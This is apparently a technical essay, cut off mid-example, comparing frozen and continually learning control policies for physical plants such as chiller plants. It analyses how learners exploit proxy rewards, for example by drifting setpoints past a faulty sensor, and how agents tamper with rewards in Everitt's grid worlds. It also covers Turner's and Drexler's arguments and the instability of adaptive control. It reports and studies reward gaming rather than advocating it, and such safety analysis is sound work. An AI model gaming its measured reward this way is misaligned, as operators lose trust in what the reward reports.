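# Frozen versus continually learning control policies in deployed physical systems

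## What can stay fixed and what can keep changing in a deployed controller

A control policy is a rule that maps sensor readings from a physical system to control actions. In a cooling plant, the readings are temperatures, flow rates and the on/off status of machines, and the actions are settings such as how cold to make the water or how many pumps to run. Engineers have traditionally written these rules by hand, but over the past decade researchers and companies have also begun to produce them by machine learning. The operator can train a learned policy once and run it unchanged, which makes it a frozen policy, or let its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) keep changing in response to data from the plant, which makes it a continual learner.

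Plants change over time as scale and dirt build up in heat exchangers, sensors lose their calibration, and the demand for cooling shifts. A frozen policy may fit the plant less and less well. A continual learner can adapt to these changes, but its updates are selected to raise a measured score, and a higher score does not always mean a better-run plant. There are also more than two options, since some systems with frozen parameters still do a great deal of optimising while they run.

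### A chiller plant

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a water-cooled chiller plant of the kind that cools large buildings. DeepMind and Google controlled the plant in live trials with the equipment company Trane. Pumps circulate water through two loops. The chilled-water loop carries heat from the building to the chillers, which are large refrigeration machines. The chillers move that heat into the condenser-water loop, which carries it to outdoor cooling towers, where evaporation removes it. Running the towers harder uses more energy but produces colder condenser water, so the chillers need less energy. The best balance depends on the weather and how much cooling the building needs.

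*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes the control of such a plant in layers. At the bottom, simple feedback loops open a valve or speed up a fan until a measurement reaches its target, called a setpoint. A supervisory layer above them chooses the setpoints, and in most chiller plants it is a hand-written program. Learning can tune the bottom loops, replace them, work alongside a model-based controller, or choose setpoints from above. Luo and colleagues used their learned policy to choose setpoints, so it never moved a valve directly.

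In reinforcement learning terms, the plant's *state* is what the controller reads, which is 50 measurements every five minutes. The *action* is a list of 12 settings, including a water-temperature setpoint for each of three chillers (between 40 and 52°F) and the number of cooling towers to run. The *reward* is the number the controller should make large, here the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes. The controller could maximise this reward by switching the plant off, so *constraints* are needed to rule that out. Luo and colleagues needed 59 constraints on actions and 24 on sensor readings, such as a 45°F (about 7°C) cap on the supply-water temperature. The software can guarantee the limits on its actions by never sending a forbidden one, but it can respect a limit on a future reading only as well as it can predict that reading.

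Formally, the task is to find the policy π that maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

subject to the constraints, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for doing this from experience. An algorithm tries actions, records the rewards that follow, and adjusts the parameters, usually written θ, so that better-paying actions become more likely. Many versions also learn an action-value function Q(s, a), a prediction of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s.

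### Training, deployment and updating

In textbook reinforcement learning, learning and operating happen together because the algorithm learns by acting on the system it controls. On a real plant, this is slow and can be dangerous. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) notes that learning may take a long time to settle and that trial and error may overheat servers and shut them down. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) cites similar risks and describes training in a simulator instead.

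Builders separate training, deployment, and updating. Training changes the policy's parameters θ before the policy controls anything, deployment connects the policy to the plant, and updating, which is optional, changes θ after that. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses all three stages. It trains a policy network on a mathematical model of a chemical process, deploys it inside a conventional feedback loop, and then fine-tunes it with data from the real process, which may differ from the model.

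The policy and the learning algorithm can run on separate computers. *Examine Approaches to Fine Tune a Deployed Policy*, a guide from MATLAB's maker, MathWorks, points out that a typical controller board lacks the memory and processing power to run the learning algorithm. One remedy is to run the policy on the board and the learning algorithm on a desktop computer. The board periodically sends its experiences to the desktop, which periodically sends back new parameters. If the desktop stops sending parameters, the policy on the board stays fixed even while the desktop keeps learning.

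### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | What changes during operation | How fast | What settles the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy network | Nothing inside the controller | Only when engineers install a new version | Engineers |
| Frozen weights with a memory | A summary of recent experience | Every control step | A rule fixed in training |
| Frozen model with run-time search | The solution to a fresh optimisation problem | Every control step | A solver with a fixed objective |
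| Periodic retraining | The parameters | Typically every day or night | A training job, sometimes followed by a test |
| Update at every control step | The parameters | Every control step | The learning rule |

A frozen policy network takes in the state and outputs an action in a single pass. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained one on logged data from a commercial data centre in China. It takes in about 80 numbers and sets fan speeds and valve openings, with 22 outputs for a room with 11 air-cooling units. In one experiment, the policy controlled four of the units for 14 days. The network's output changes with server load, but because its parameters θ are constant, the same readings produce the same action on the last day as on the first.

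A controller with frozen weights (the network's parameters) can still respond differently to identical readings if it has a memory. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for the chilled-water valves in a hotel. Its first version has frozen weights and has run on 104 units since September 2026 in shadow mode, which means that the software logs its proposed valve positions without executing them. Part of the network condenses the last twenty steps of states, actions and rewards (100 minutes, at five minutes a step) into a summary, which the policy takes as an extra input. Because this history includes rewards, the valve positions can even depend on how much reward recent actions earned. This is a modest kind of learning that changes no weights and is lost as the window moves on.

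A memory that nobody clears is harder to classify. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, uses both "continual learning" and "frozen-weights agents" in its subtitle. The parameters of such an agent are frozen, but its behaviour may still change as long as it keeps storing feedback.

Run-time search keeps the model fixed and leaves the choice of action open. In Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, the setting is a pair of simulated plants, a polymer reactor starting up and a paper machine changing grade. Before deployment the method learns two things from old operating logs: a value function Q, and a second network that measures how far a state and action lie from anything in the logs. Both then stay frozen. At every control step a numerical solver looks for the action a that maximises

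Q(s, a) − λ₁ · (distance from the logged data) − λ₂ · (size of the change from the previous action)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty. The first penalty is there because Q is unreliable where the logs are thin. It may predict a high value for an action that no operator ever tried, and a solver that maximises Q will tend to land on just such an action. Durkin and colleagues note that a policy network can pick up the same fault. The network picks it up in training, though, and freezing stops the search there. With run-time search the optimisation starts again at each step, in states that nobody may have tested, against whatever errors the frozen model contains.

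A frozen controller can still optimise at run time, whether or not it uses a learned value function. For example, model predictive control, which *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) lists among the main approaches to data-centre cooling, repeatedly solves a constrained optimisation problem as the plant runs.

Luo and colleagues' chiller plant controller combines run-time search with periodic retraining and has no policy network. Every five minutes, it generates up to about 100,000 permitted actions, and ten neural networks predict each action's effect on energy use and the constrained readings over the next fifteen minutes. The controller drops any action whose predicted readings break a limit, with a margin that widens where the networks disagree. It then usually picks the action with the lowest predicted energy use, including a penalty for disagreement,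 but 5% of the time it tries a promising, uncertain one instead. The networks retrain every day on the data collected so far, which grows by only around 300 samples a day. Later samples come from the controller's own choices. Luo and colleagues eventually trained on those samples alone and discarded ten times as much data from the old rule-based program, because that program had varied its settings too little to show what each one did.

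Retraining can change a controller's objective as well as its predictions. The home heating and cooling controller in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) updated its model of the house every two hours on the first day and every 24 hours after that. It updated the weights in its cost function on the same schedule, so the balance between comfort and power use also changed over time.

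The temperature forecaster in Ali and colleagues' hotel is the clearest case there of parameters that change at every control step. Every five minutes it predicts the next temperature for each unit. When the real reading arrives, it adjusts its parameters by one small step to reduce the error, then predicts again. It has no separate training phase. The forecaster does not control anything, and its output does not yet feed the valve policy, so it illustrates the speed of continual updating better than the risks. Adaptive control, an older branch of engineering in which controllers continuously adjust their own settings, applies the same idea to the control action.

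### Frozen by the hour, learning by the month

In a table of earlier controllers, Ali and colleagues list the chiller-plant system as "frozen" under "deployed" and "periodic" under "online". Both entries are correct, because the system uses one set of parameters over an hour but about thirty over a month, each trained partly on what its predecessors did. Whether a system counts as frozen therefore depends on the period considered, and a safety argument that relies on the term should include that period.

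How often a system updates is also a poor guide to how much it learns. The second version of the hotel's valve controller, which has likewise run only in shadow mode, learns at 02:00 each night and makes up to 10,000 parameter updates in about 45 minutes. The forecaster makes one update per cycle, which comes to 288 a day. The system that is frozen all day may thus take some 35 times as many learning steps as the one that never stops. (Step counts are a crude measure, and the nightly learner also carries a penalty for straying from the policy already in service.)

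The slower schedule does leave time for testing. After each night's training, software scores the new policy on Sundays held out of the training data before it may replace the old one, and the old file remains available for a rollback. This kind of test is called an update gate. Five-minute updates leave much less time for one. The forecaster's protections mostly screen incoming data by rejecting missing or impossible readings. They also cap the size of each learning step, so that one bad reading can move any parameter only slightly. A long run of slightly bad readings could still add up to a large change, since each of them could pass.

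Some parts can stay fixed under all five arrangements. One is a safety envelope, a set of fixed limits on what the controller can do. In the hotel, a rule with no learnable parameters stops any command from moving a valve by more than ten percentage points per step. In the chiller plant, the rule-based program stays as the fallback controller. It takes over when the learned system breaks a constraint by more than the tolerated amount or finds no permissible action, and a person has to flip a switch before the learned system can resume control.

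### Proxies and exploitation

A controller can only respond to what instruments measure. A proxy is a measured quantity that the controller's designers reward or constrain in place of the outcome the operator wants. Exploitation, which need not be intentional, means improving the proxy in a way that does not improve the intended outcome or that harms it.

The reward for the hotel's valve controller, for example, penalises rooms that are too far from their target temperature and units that use too much energy. Ali and colleagues could also have included a bonus for using less energy than the target, but they set it to zero because a closed valve would earn it while comfort collapsed. A closed valve draws no cooling, so it would collect the bonus at every step. The room would warm up, but the comfort penalty reaches its maximum at 2°C from the target, so a room 6°C too hot is penalised no more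 than one 2°C too hot. If the bonus were large enough, keeping the valve shut would earn more reward than any other policy.

The chiller plant has proxies too. Its reward is metered energy, and its 45°F limit applies to a sensor reading, which may differ from the water's actual temperature. If the sensor came to read two degrees low, the plant could save energy by sending out water at 47°F while the sensor still read 45°F. A policy that kept learning would drift toward warmer water if it tried slightly warmer settings and energy use fell, even if it had no representation of the sensor fault. A frozen policy would not search for ways to exploit the fault, but it might still send out water that was too warm, and it would permanently keep any exploit it had learned in training.

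Freezing a policy does not remove all pressure towards exploitation, because training and run-time search also create it. The case for freezing therefore depends on how much pressure continued learning adds, and on how much worse a frozen policy performs when the plant changes. It also depends on how well safeguards work, since few operators would let a policy update itself unwatched. The main safeguards are checks that each update must pass and monitoring for drift, which is gradual change in the plant, the sensors or the controller that makes earlier tests less valid.

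## Causal arguments: when continued learning creates pressure to exploit the plant

A learning controller changes itself by a rule that, in its simplest form, reads

new parameters = old parameters + step size × estimated gradient of measured reward

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters θ raises the reward fastest, and the step size α sets how far the parameters move. Calculating the gradient exactly would require a perfect model of the plant, so the algorithm estimates it from trials.

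A controller with a single parameter shows how. Let θ be the chilled-water setpoint. At each step the controller adds a small random nudge ε, with variance σ², sends the setpoint θ + ε to the chillers and records the reward r. A standard estimate of the gradient, from an algorithm called REINFORCE, is

(r − b) · ε / σ²

where b is the recent average reward. When a warm nudge coincides with a better-than-average reward, θ goes up, and when a cold nudge does, θ goes down. If each degree of warming adds k to the reward, the estimate averages out to k and the setpoint climbs by α × k per update. The number k is everything the rule takes from the plant, and it carries no record of why warmer water scored better.

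Suppose each chiller holds its setpoint accurately using its own thermometer, while a 45°F limit applies to the reading of a separate sensor in the supply pipe. The setpoint has settled at 45°F because anything warmer is penalized. Then the pipe sensor starts to read two degrees low. Water at 45°F now registers as 43°F, so warming it up to 47°F saves energy without penalty. With k = 1 and α = 0.01 (invented values), the setpoint rises by an average of 0.01°F per update. It gets close to 47°F after about 200 updates, or roughly 17 hours at one update every five minutes.

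In a continually learning controller, the parameters set the action, the action changes the plant, the plant changes the sensor reading, the reading determines the reward, and the reward changes the parameters. Freezing removes the last link in this loop. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues for continual learning in deployed systems, describes freezing similarly, as setting the step size to zero and stopping the search over policies at one value of θ. From then on, saving energy does not make warm water more likely the next day, because nothing that happens in the plant can reinforce one behaviour over another.

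Freezing a policy stops the plant's data from changing it, but readings still reach the policy as inputs. If it learned in training to raise the setpoint whenever the pipe reads cold, it will do so for the faulty sensor too, within minutes and without any further learning. Periodic retraining keeps the plant's data from changing the policy only between one retraining and the next. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate learning rule, and a nightly job that trains on the plant's own rewards lets those rewards change the policy once a night.

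### Three conditions for exploitation

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to check whether a closed circle could lead to exploitation. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects, with separate symbols for the agent's decisions, its rewards and everything else. An agent has an "instrumental goal" to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. On the diagram, such an event must lie on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. If no such path passes through the event, the agent has no incentive to cause it. As the paper makes clear, a diagram can rule out an incentive but never establish one, since an arrow marks an influence that may turn out to be zero.

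The pipe sensor in a chiller plant plainly does lie on such a path. Getting from a possible incentive to actual exploitation seems to take three further conditions:

- Divergence: the proxy and the intended outcome come apart in states that the plant can reach.
- Reach: exploration or generalisation takes the controller into those states.
- Credit: the learner attributes the gain to the action that produced it, within the horizon over which it counts reward.

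The argument that all three conditions are needed comes from the update rule. If the reward does not diverge from what is good for the plant, an update that raises the reward also improves the plant. If the learner cannot reach the exploit, no trial samples it, so the estimated gradient contains no information about it. If the learner cannot connect the gain in reward to the action that produced it, the gain adds noise to the gradient estimate but no consistent direction. The parameters might still drift into an exploit by chance, but the updates would not keep them there.

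Divergence is a matter of slopes. Write J(θ) for the expected measured reward and V(θ) for the value of what the operator wants. A small update along the gradient of J changes V by roughly

α · (∇J · ∇V)

which is negative when the two gradients point in opposing directions. The size of a measurement error is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is. An energy meter that always reads 10% low leaves the ranking of actions by energy use exactly as it was. The pipe sensor's error is just as constant, but it acts through a limit, and between 45 and 47°F it replaces a penalty with a saving.

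An operator can weaken this condition with a second sensor, or with a fixed limit tight enough to keep the system out of the affected states. Luo and colleagues allowed chiller setpoints of up to 52°F, and a range that wide would allow the whole two-degree climb. Capping the setpoint at 45°F would stop the climb regardless of the pipe sensor's reading, but it would also rule out warmer setpoints when they were harmless.

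People tend to overestimate a learner's ability to reach an exploit. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, points out that the theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy depend on a kind of exploration that no real system does. In value iteration, the value of a large reward spreads back step by step through every state that leads to it, so the learner would go and fetch a drug from the other side of the world if it were rewarding enough. Real learners don't try every action, because doing so would soon destroy them, so many high-reward exploits go undiscovered.

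This argument is persuasive for an exploit that takes twenty unusual actions in a row. It has less force for the pipe sensor, because the reward rises with every fraction of a degree up to 47°F, so small random changes are enough to get there. Ageing equipment can also expose a controller to an exploit without any exploration. In the example, the sensor fault developed in states the controller already visited every day. And a neural network shares its parameters across states, so an update from a mild night can shift the setpoint for a hot afternoon, even if the controller has tried nothing new that afternoon.

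Reducing exploration weakens the pressure to exploit the plant, but a continual learner that never varies its actions would collect data as uninformative as the old logs that Luo and colleagues discarded.

With a discount factor γ, a reward that arrives n steps after an action counts for γⁿ of its value. If each step takes five minutes, a fifteen-minute horizon corresponds to a γ of about two-thirds, and a saving that arrives six hours later counts for less than a trillionth of its value. With γ = 0.99, it would count for about half. If an operator measured savings against the controller's own first week, a learner with a long enough horizon could in principle gain by wasting energy that week, because the higher baseline would make later savings look larger. A learner with a fifteen-minute horizon would have almost no incentive to do this, since it discounts those later savings to nearly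 zero.

A short horizon leaves out slow harms as well as slow gains. If the controller cuts the cooling, energy use falls at once, but the rooms may take an hour to become uncomfortable. A score that covers only the first fifteen minutes counts the saving but not the discomfort, so an operator who shortens the horizon to weaken credit may strengthen divergence. Limits on readings help only if some reading changes early enough.

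A process outside the learner may also optimize over a longer horizon than the learner does. If engineers compare versions every month and keep the one with the lowest energy bill, they can favor versions whose actions take weeks to lower the bill. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports this effect in toy experiments with an automated outer loop around short-sighted learners.

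### What a frozen policy keeps

All three conditions can hold during training, and freezing a policy does not remove the exploits it has already learned. Training in a simulator involves the same feedback loop, with simulated sensors in place of real ones. If the simulator omits the fact that a chiller trips when its condenser water gets too cold, training will favour very cold condenser water, since it saves chiller energy and the simulated chiller never trips. The frozen policy will still favour very cold water when engineers install it on the real plant, where the chiller can trip.

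On the real plant, this exploit trips the chiller and lowers the measured reward. A continual learner would therefore tend to unlearn it after some trips, while a frozen policy would repeat it until somebody intervened. An exploit that also raises the measured reward on the real plant, such as one that relies on a sensor error the simulator happened to reproduce, would survive in either case.

Direct evidence for the argument about faulty simulators is limited. Behdin and colleagues note that policies trained purely in simulation often fail on physical robots because friction, mass and inertia are hard to model and real sensors add noise and delay. But a policy can fail to transfer simply because it wasn't trained with real friction, without ever having exploited an error in the simulator. Most such failures may well be of this kind.

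Run-time search keeps optimising after the freeze, and it can exploit a model's errors even if they average zero across all actions. The action with the highest prediction has probably been overestimated, an effect decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. The bias grows with the number of options. If the roughly 100,000 actions that Luo and colleagues' controller can compare at each step were all equally good, with independent and normally distributed prediction errors, the highest prediction would be too high by about 4.4 standard deviations on average. Neighbouring actions share much of their error, so the real figure must be much lower, but the bias is always towards overestimation.

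Luo and colleagues' penalty for disagreement among their ten networks works against this bias, since an overly favorable prediction from one network usually differs from those of the other nine. The penalty cannot catch an error that all ten share. If they were all trained on the same pipe sensor, and it read low, they would predict its readings correctly and treat water at 47°F as acceptable.

Continued learning therefore corrects the model's errors in predicting the meter reading, which leaves a search over the updated model less to exploit. But if the meter measures the plant incorrectly, new data trains the model to predict the incorrect readings more accurately. A frozen model with run-time search keeps its prediction errors, which recur whenever the same conditions return. It does not get better at exploiting a sensor that failed after the freeze, although its existing predictions may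 already lead it to use the extra room the failure creates.

Behdin and colleagues reject the view that freezing is the safer choice. They argue that fixed policies either degrade unsafely or need human intervention, which carries its own risks. This is a fair point about plants that change, though its weight depends on how fast performance degrades. But they restrict their case to what they call measurable deployment, where a trustworthy reward signal is available after deployment, and they grant that a degrading sensor may corrupt the learning signal. That restriction in effect assumes that divergence is absent. Their conclusion looks sound where the operator has good reason to trust the reward, but that trust is in doubt in a plant whose instruments age along with its pumps.

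### Does the controller pursue its reward?

The argument so far does not depend on any claim about what a controller wants. Much of the literature on exploitation does include such claims, but mostly about systems far more capable than a setpoint controller, so they may not all apply here.

Turner defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. He argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such systems, because reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the robot gets better at finding and grabbing rubbish. It may later learn that the button delivers reward, but its training never reinforced a computation about getting the button pressed, so it has no particular tendency to seize the button.

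Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce policies that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, for example, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people mostly pursue other things.

The setpoint controller partly supports his claim. If we freeze its policy at 47°F and then repair the pipe sensor, it keeps sending out water at 47°F despite a penalty at every step, because it learned to send out warm water, not to seek reward. If the updates stay on, the penalty pushes the setpoint back to about 45°F, so the update rule does follow the reward.

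Turner's reply to the selection argument also assumes that reward keeps coinciding with the outcomes that usually accompany it. When the sensor fails, they no longer coincide, and every later update reinforces whatever earns reward. Turner accepts that a robot that bumps into its reward button by accident early in training would become more likely to press it again. His remedy is to keep the button away until the system can model the effects of pressing it. He expects the system will then decline, because pressing would change what it cares about. A setpoint controller will never be able to model those effects, so its button would have to stay out of reach permanently. This isn't possible in a chiller plant, where the equivalent of the button is a sensor in the supply pipe that the controller acts on.

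In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE. Luo and colleagues' controller does not use such a method. It mostly chooses actions by their predicted energy use, so it is hard to see what it would mean to say that predicted reward is not its target.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) treats advanced AI as a collection of services and separates the development process from the product. A learning algorithm can produce and upgrade a system without being part of that system. In his example, self-driving cars do not learn individually, but a central process learns from the whole fleet, and engineers can test each upgrade before release. He also argues that a system whose task is bounded in scope and duration gains nothing from accumulating resources or protecting itself, and that optimising it for the task tends to remove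 such behaviour as waste.

A controller with a fifteen-minute horizon is tightly bounded, so Drexler's argument rules out the more alarming possibilities. Such a controller would gain nothing by resisting a shutdown planned for the next day. It could still find small exploits, though. If Ali and colleagues had not set the bonus to zero, the controller would have earned reward for a shut valve within a single five-minute step.

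The advice to develop centrally fits some plants better than others. The time needed to gather a given amount of experience falls in proportion to the number of similar machines, so a hotel with 104 near-identical units could follow the self-driving model, but a single chiller plant has no fleet to learn from. Separating development from operation also helps less than it seems to if the central process trains on the plant's own rewards. The feedback loop is then slower and leaves time for testing, but it still exists. Drexler warns that distinctions between system levels are no guarantee, since "levels can be collapsed". A controller that updates at every step has collapsed them, because the developer and the product are the same running program.

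### Tampering with the reward

Everitt and colleagues study reward tampering, a narrower fault than exploitation in general. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. An agent tampers when it inappropriately influences the process that turns the intended reward into the observed one. It can do this by altering the reward function itself or the information that feeds into it.

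Their examples are small grid worlds in which an agent earns reward by pushing diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, two floor tiles hold the reward values for the two types of object. The agent that gets the most reward steps on the tiles until both types are worth +1, then collects everything. In another version, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own field of view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering its view with them and looking at the goal area.

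Tampering is a causal concept, so it applies even to a controller with no intentions. If a sensor fails by itself and the controller warms the water behind it, that is exploitation but not tampering, because the controller did not change how the sensor relates to the water. But if some combination of pump speeds leaves a pocket of still, cold water around the sensor, and the controller learns to use that combination because the readings look good, it would be tampering with an input, even if it had only one or two parameters. This might also be harder to diagnose, because a technician who tests the sensor with the pumps in their normal state would find nothing wrong with it.

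Everitt and colleagues analyse one remedy, which bases the reward on the agent's belief about the underlying state, formed from its whole history, rather than on the latest observation. A chiller plant could do something similar by estimating the supply temperature from the chillers' own thermometers, the flows and the cooling load, and scoring that estimate instead of the pipe reading. This works only if the other instruments contain the missing information. Continual learning can also make the remedy fail, because retraining can change how the model encodes the belief that a fixed reward function has to interpret. In their illustration, one model represents 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and its successor represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9), so the unchanged reward function now encourages the opposite behaviour.

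A second remedy applies when the reward function changes over time, as it did in the home heating controller that re-estimated its cost weights every day. The controller plans each action as though the current weights will last. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that plans this way has no instrumental goal to influence the later weights, under stated assumptions, one of which is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The result covers only incentives, so the weights can still drift as a side effect of the data that the controller's actions generate.

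An engineer can use these diagrams as a checklist for a fifteen-minute controller, listing the quantities that lie between an action and the reward and asking which of them the action can change within fifteen minutes. The list includes the pipe reading but not the nightly retraining job, whose effects arrive too late to count in any decision. The job will still reinforce whatever scored well during the day. Everitt and colleagues derived their results for systems that learn while deployed, where they consider the problem clearest, but they expect many of the results to apply in some form to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases.

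### One optimiser or two

Turner and Drexler both treat the trained policy as separate from the process that trains it. Behdin and colleagues instead define an agent as a function that maps the full history of observations and actions to the next action, with a learning rule that determines how that function changes. The policy and the learner are therefore parts of the same agent under their definition.

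An experiment would be more informative than a definition. The experimenter disturbs the link between the plant and the reward, waits, and checks whether the behaviour changes to raise the measured reward again. The frozen setpoint policy fails this test however long the wait, because it stays at 47°F and keeps incurring the penalty. The same policy with updates every five minutes fails after ten minutes but passes after about a day. The policy and learner therefore behave as one optimiser over periods much longer than learning takes, and as a fixed rule over shorter ones. With nightly retraining, the system that passes includes the training job and any gate after it, as well as the engineers if they choose among versions by energy bill.

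Testing a policy at a setpoint of 45°F offers little assurance if the setpoint may be close to 47°F by the next day. For a continual learner, the operator has to test the update rule running against the plant's sensors, including the ways those sensors might fail. This test is much harder to write than one for a fixed policy because nobody has a complete list of the failures.

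## Mathematical results on controllers that adjust themselves

Since the 1950s, control engineers have studied the update rule and the plant as one system. This field, adaptive control, grew largely out of autopilot design, because a fast aircraft meets conditions too varied for one set of fixed controller settings. An X-15 rocket plane that crashed in 1967 was using one of these adaptive autopilots. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace back to 1957 a definition of an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. By that definition it is a continual learner, but it often has only two or three parameters. Because it has so few, engineers can prove things about it, such as whether the plant's signals stay bounded while the controller keeps changing.

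### How an adaptive controller updates

An early update rule, known as the MIT rule, dates from 1958:

dθ/dt = −γ · e · ∂e/∂θ

Here e is the tracking error, the gap between what the plant does and what it should do, and γ sets the speed of adaptation. The rule is gradient descent on the squared error, so it closely resembles the rule that raises a measured reward. Adapting this way could make the plant unstable, especially when the adjustments lagged behind the measured error. In the 1960s and 1970s researchers replaced this rule with ones derived from stability proofs.

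One of the two designs that came out of this work is model-reference adaptive control. The engineer specifies a reference model, a simulated system that responds to commands the way the plant should, and the controller adjusts its settings to reduce the difference between the plant's response and the model's. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) simulate a joint whose friction suddenly drops to a hundredth of its former value. The adaptive controller quickly retunes itself and keeps tracking its target. This result is a strong argument for adaptation, although the simulation includes no disturbances.

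The other design, the self-tuning regulator, fits a model of the plant to the incoming data and computes each action as though the fitted model were exactly right.

### What the proofs assume

Most stability proofs rely on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that measures how far the system is from where it should be and that never increases as the system runs. A small example shows how this works. Let y be the water level in a tank, in centimetres above or below its target, and let a pump add or remove water at a rate u. The controller sets

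u = −k · y and dk/dt = γ · y²

so it pushes back in proportion to the error and raises its gain k for as long as an error remains. Annaswamy and Fradkov give this law in a more general form. For any positive number k*, the quantity

V = y² + (k − k*)²/γ

changes at the rate −2k*·y², so it falls whenever the level is off target. The level must therefore return to its target and k must settle. With k* set to zero, V stays constant, which gives the final gain. If γ = 1 and the tank starts 1 cm off target with k = 0, then k ends at exactly 1. The controller has found a working gain without a model of the tank.

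Proofs for more complicated plants require more prior knowledge. For what it calls the ideal case, the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) requires the engineer to know the delay before an action takes effect, upper limits on the complexity of the plant's equations, and the sign of the action's first effect. Model-reference control also requires that there be a fixed setting of the gains that makes the plant behave exactly like the reference model. The standard proofs exclude plants with unstable zeros, roughly those that first respond in the wrong direction.

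A cooling plant can easily break these assumptions. When pumps slow down, water takes longer to reach a distant room, so the delay changes. In a building whose pipes carry chilled water in summer and hot water in winter, opening a valve has opposite effects in the two seasons.

### A gain that only rises

The tank example has so far assumed no sensor noise. Suppose the level sensor jitters by about a millimetre, which gives a variance of 0.01 cm². When the tank is exactly on target, the reading y is pure noise, but y² still averages 0.01, so with γ = 1 the gain rises by about 0.01 per second. The gain never falls, because y² is never negative.

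A higher gain would do no harm if the pump responded instantly. Suppose instead that the pump and its valve each add a lag of 0.1 seconds. The loop's behaviour then depends on the roots of

0.01s³ + 0.2s² + s + k = 0

and disturbances die away only if 0.2 × 1 is greater than 0.01 × k, which means that k must stay below 20. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, derive a general condition for plants of this type, and it gives the same limit. Starting from k = 1, the gain reaches 20 after 1,900 seconds, or about 32 minutes. The level then begins to swing with a period of about 0.6 seconds. The swings increase y², which raises k faster still.

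This calculation treats the loop as if k were constant at each moment, which is reasonable because k moves so slowly. It also ignores the noise that the controller itself pumps into the tank. If the sensor's error takes a fresh, independent value every hundredth of a second, the average of y² is closer to

0.01 × (1 + 0.1k/(20 − k))

This is 10% above the simple figure at k = 10 and 90% above it at k = 18. It makes the failure occur earlier, at about 26 minutes. Noise that varies slowly would give a different figure because the pump could partly cancel it.

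### Rohrs's counterexamples

The tank's law is unusually fragile because its gain cannot fall. But *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that the leading algorithms of the time had a similar weakness, even though their gains could rise and fall.

Those algorithms multiply the error by another signal from the loop and add up the product over time. If both signals contain a sine wave of the same frequency, with amplitudes a and c and a phase difference φ, their product has a constant part, ½ac·cos φ. The running total of this part grows in proportion to time, however small the waves are. Rohrs and colleagues describe the update mechanism as having infinite gain, because the ratio of its output to its input has no upper limit.

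They found that instability could result from a command containing a sine wave at the wrong frequency or from a disturbance at any frequency, including a constant offset. By contrast, a disturbance does not affect whether a fixed linear controller is stable, so freezing the controller removes this danger, provided that the frozen settings are stable.

Hussain and colleagues give the main part of the plant as 2/(s + 1), which settles at twice its input with a time constant of one second. It is followed by a fast component that the designer has left out of the model, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which behaves much like two further lags of about 0.07 seconds each. The reference model is 3/(s + 3). The ideal feedback gain is 1, and the loop becomes unstable at a gain of about 17, so a fixed controller would have a wide stability margin.

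In a simulation by Hussain and colleagues, the command was 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t), a steady value plus a wave of about 2.6 cycles per second. At that frequency the complete plant lags by half a cycle, so feedback meant to oppose the wave reinforces it. The gain started at 0.65 and drifted upwards for 1,377.5 seconds, about 23 minutes, until it reached an imposed limit of 16.7. When they removed the limit, the system became unstable. With a slightly larger wave at about half the frequency, the gain never came near the limit.

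An earlier version of the paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), concluded that physical systems running these algorithms would eventually become unstable. The 1985 version limited the warning to algorithms implemented exactly as published, and called for work on how the systems in use differed from the published versions. The narrower claim seems better supported because, although every real plant has fast dynamics that its model omits, the speed of the drift depends on the signals, and practical controllers often include limits that the theory left out.

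### Persistent excitation and bursting

An adaptive controller can hold its target perfectly with the wrong parameters. Annaswamy and Fradkov illustrate this with an example from Anderson's 1985 paper on bursting. The plant's next output is a times its present output plus b times the action. With invented values of a = 0.9 and b = 1, and a target of 1, the closed loop is

next y = (0.9 − θ₁) · y + θ₂

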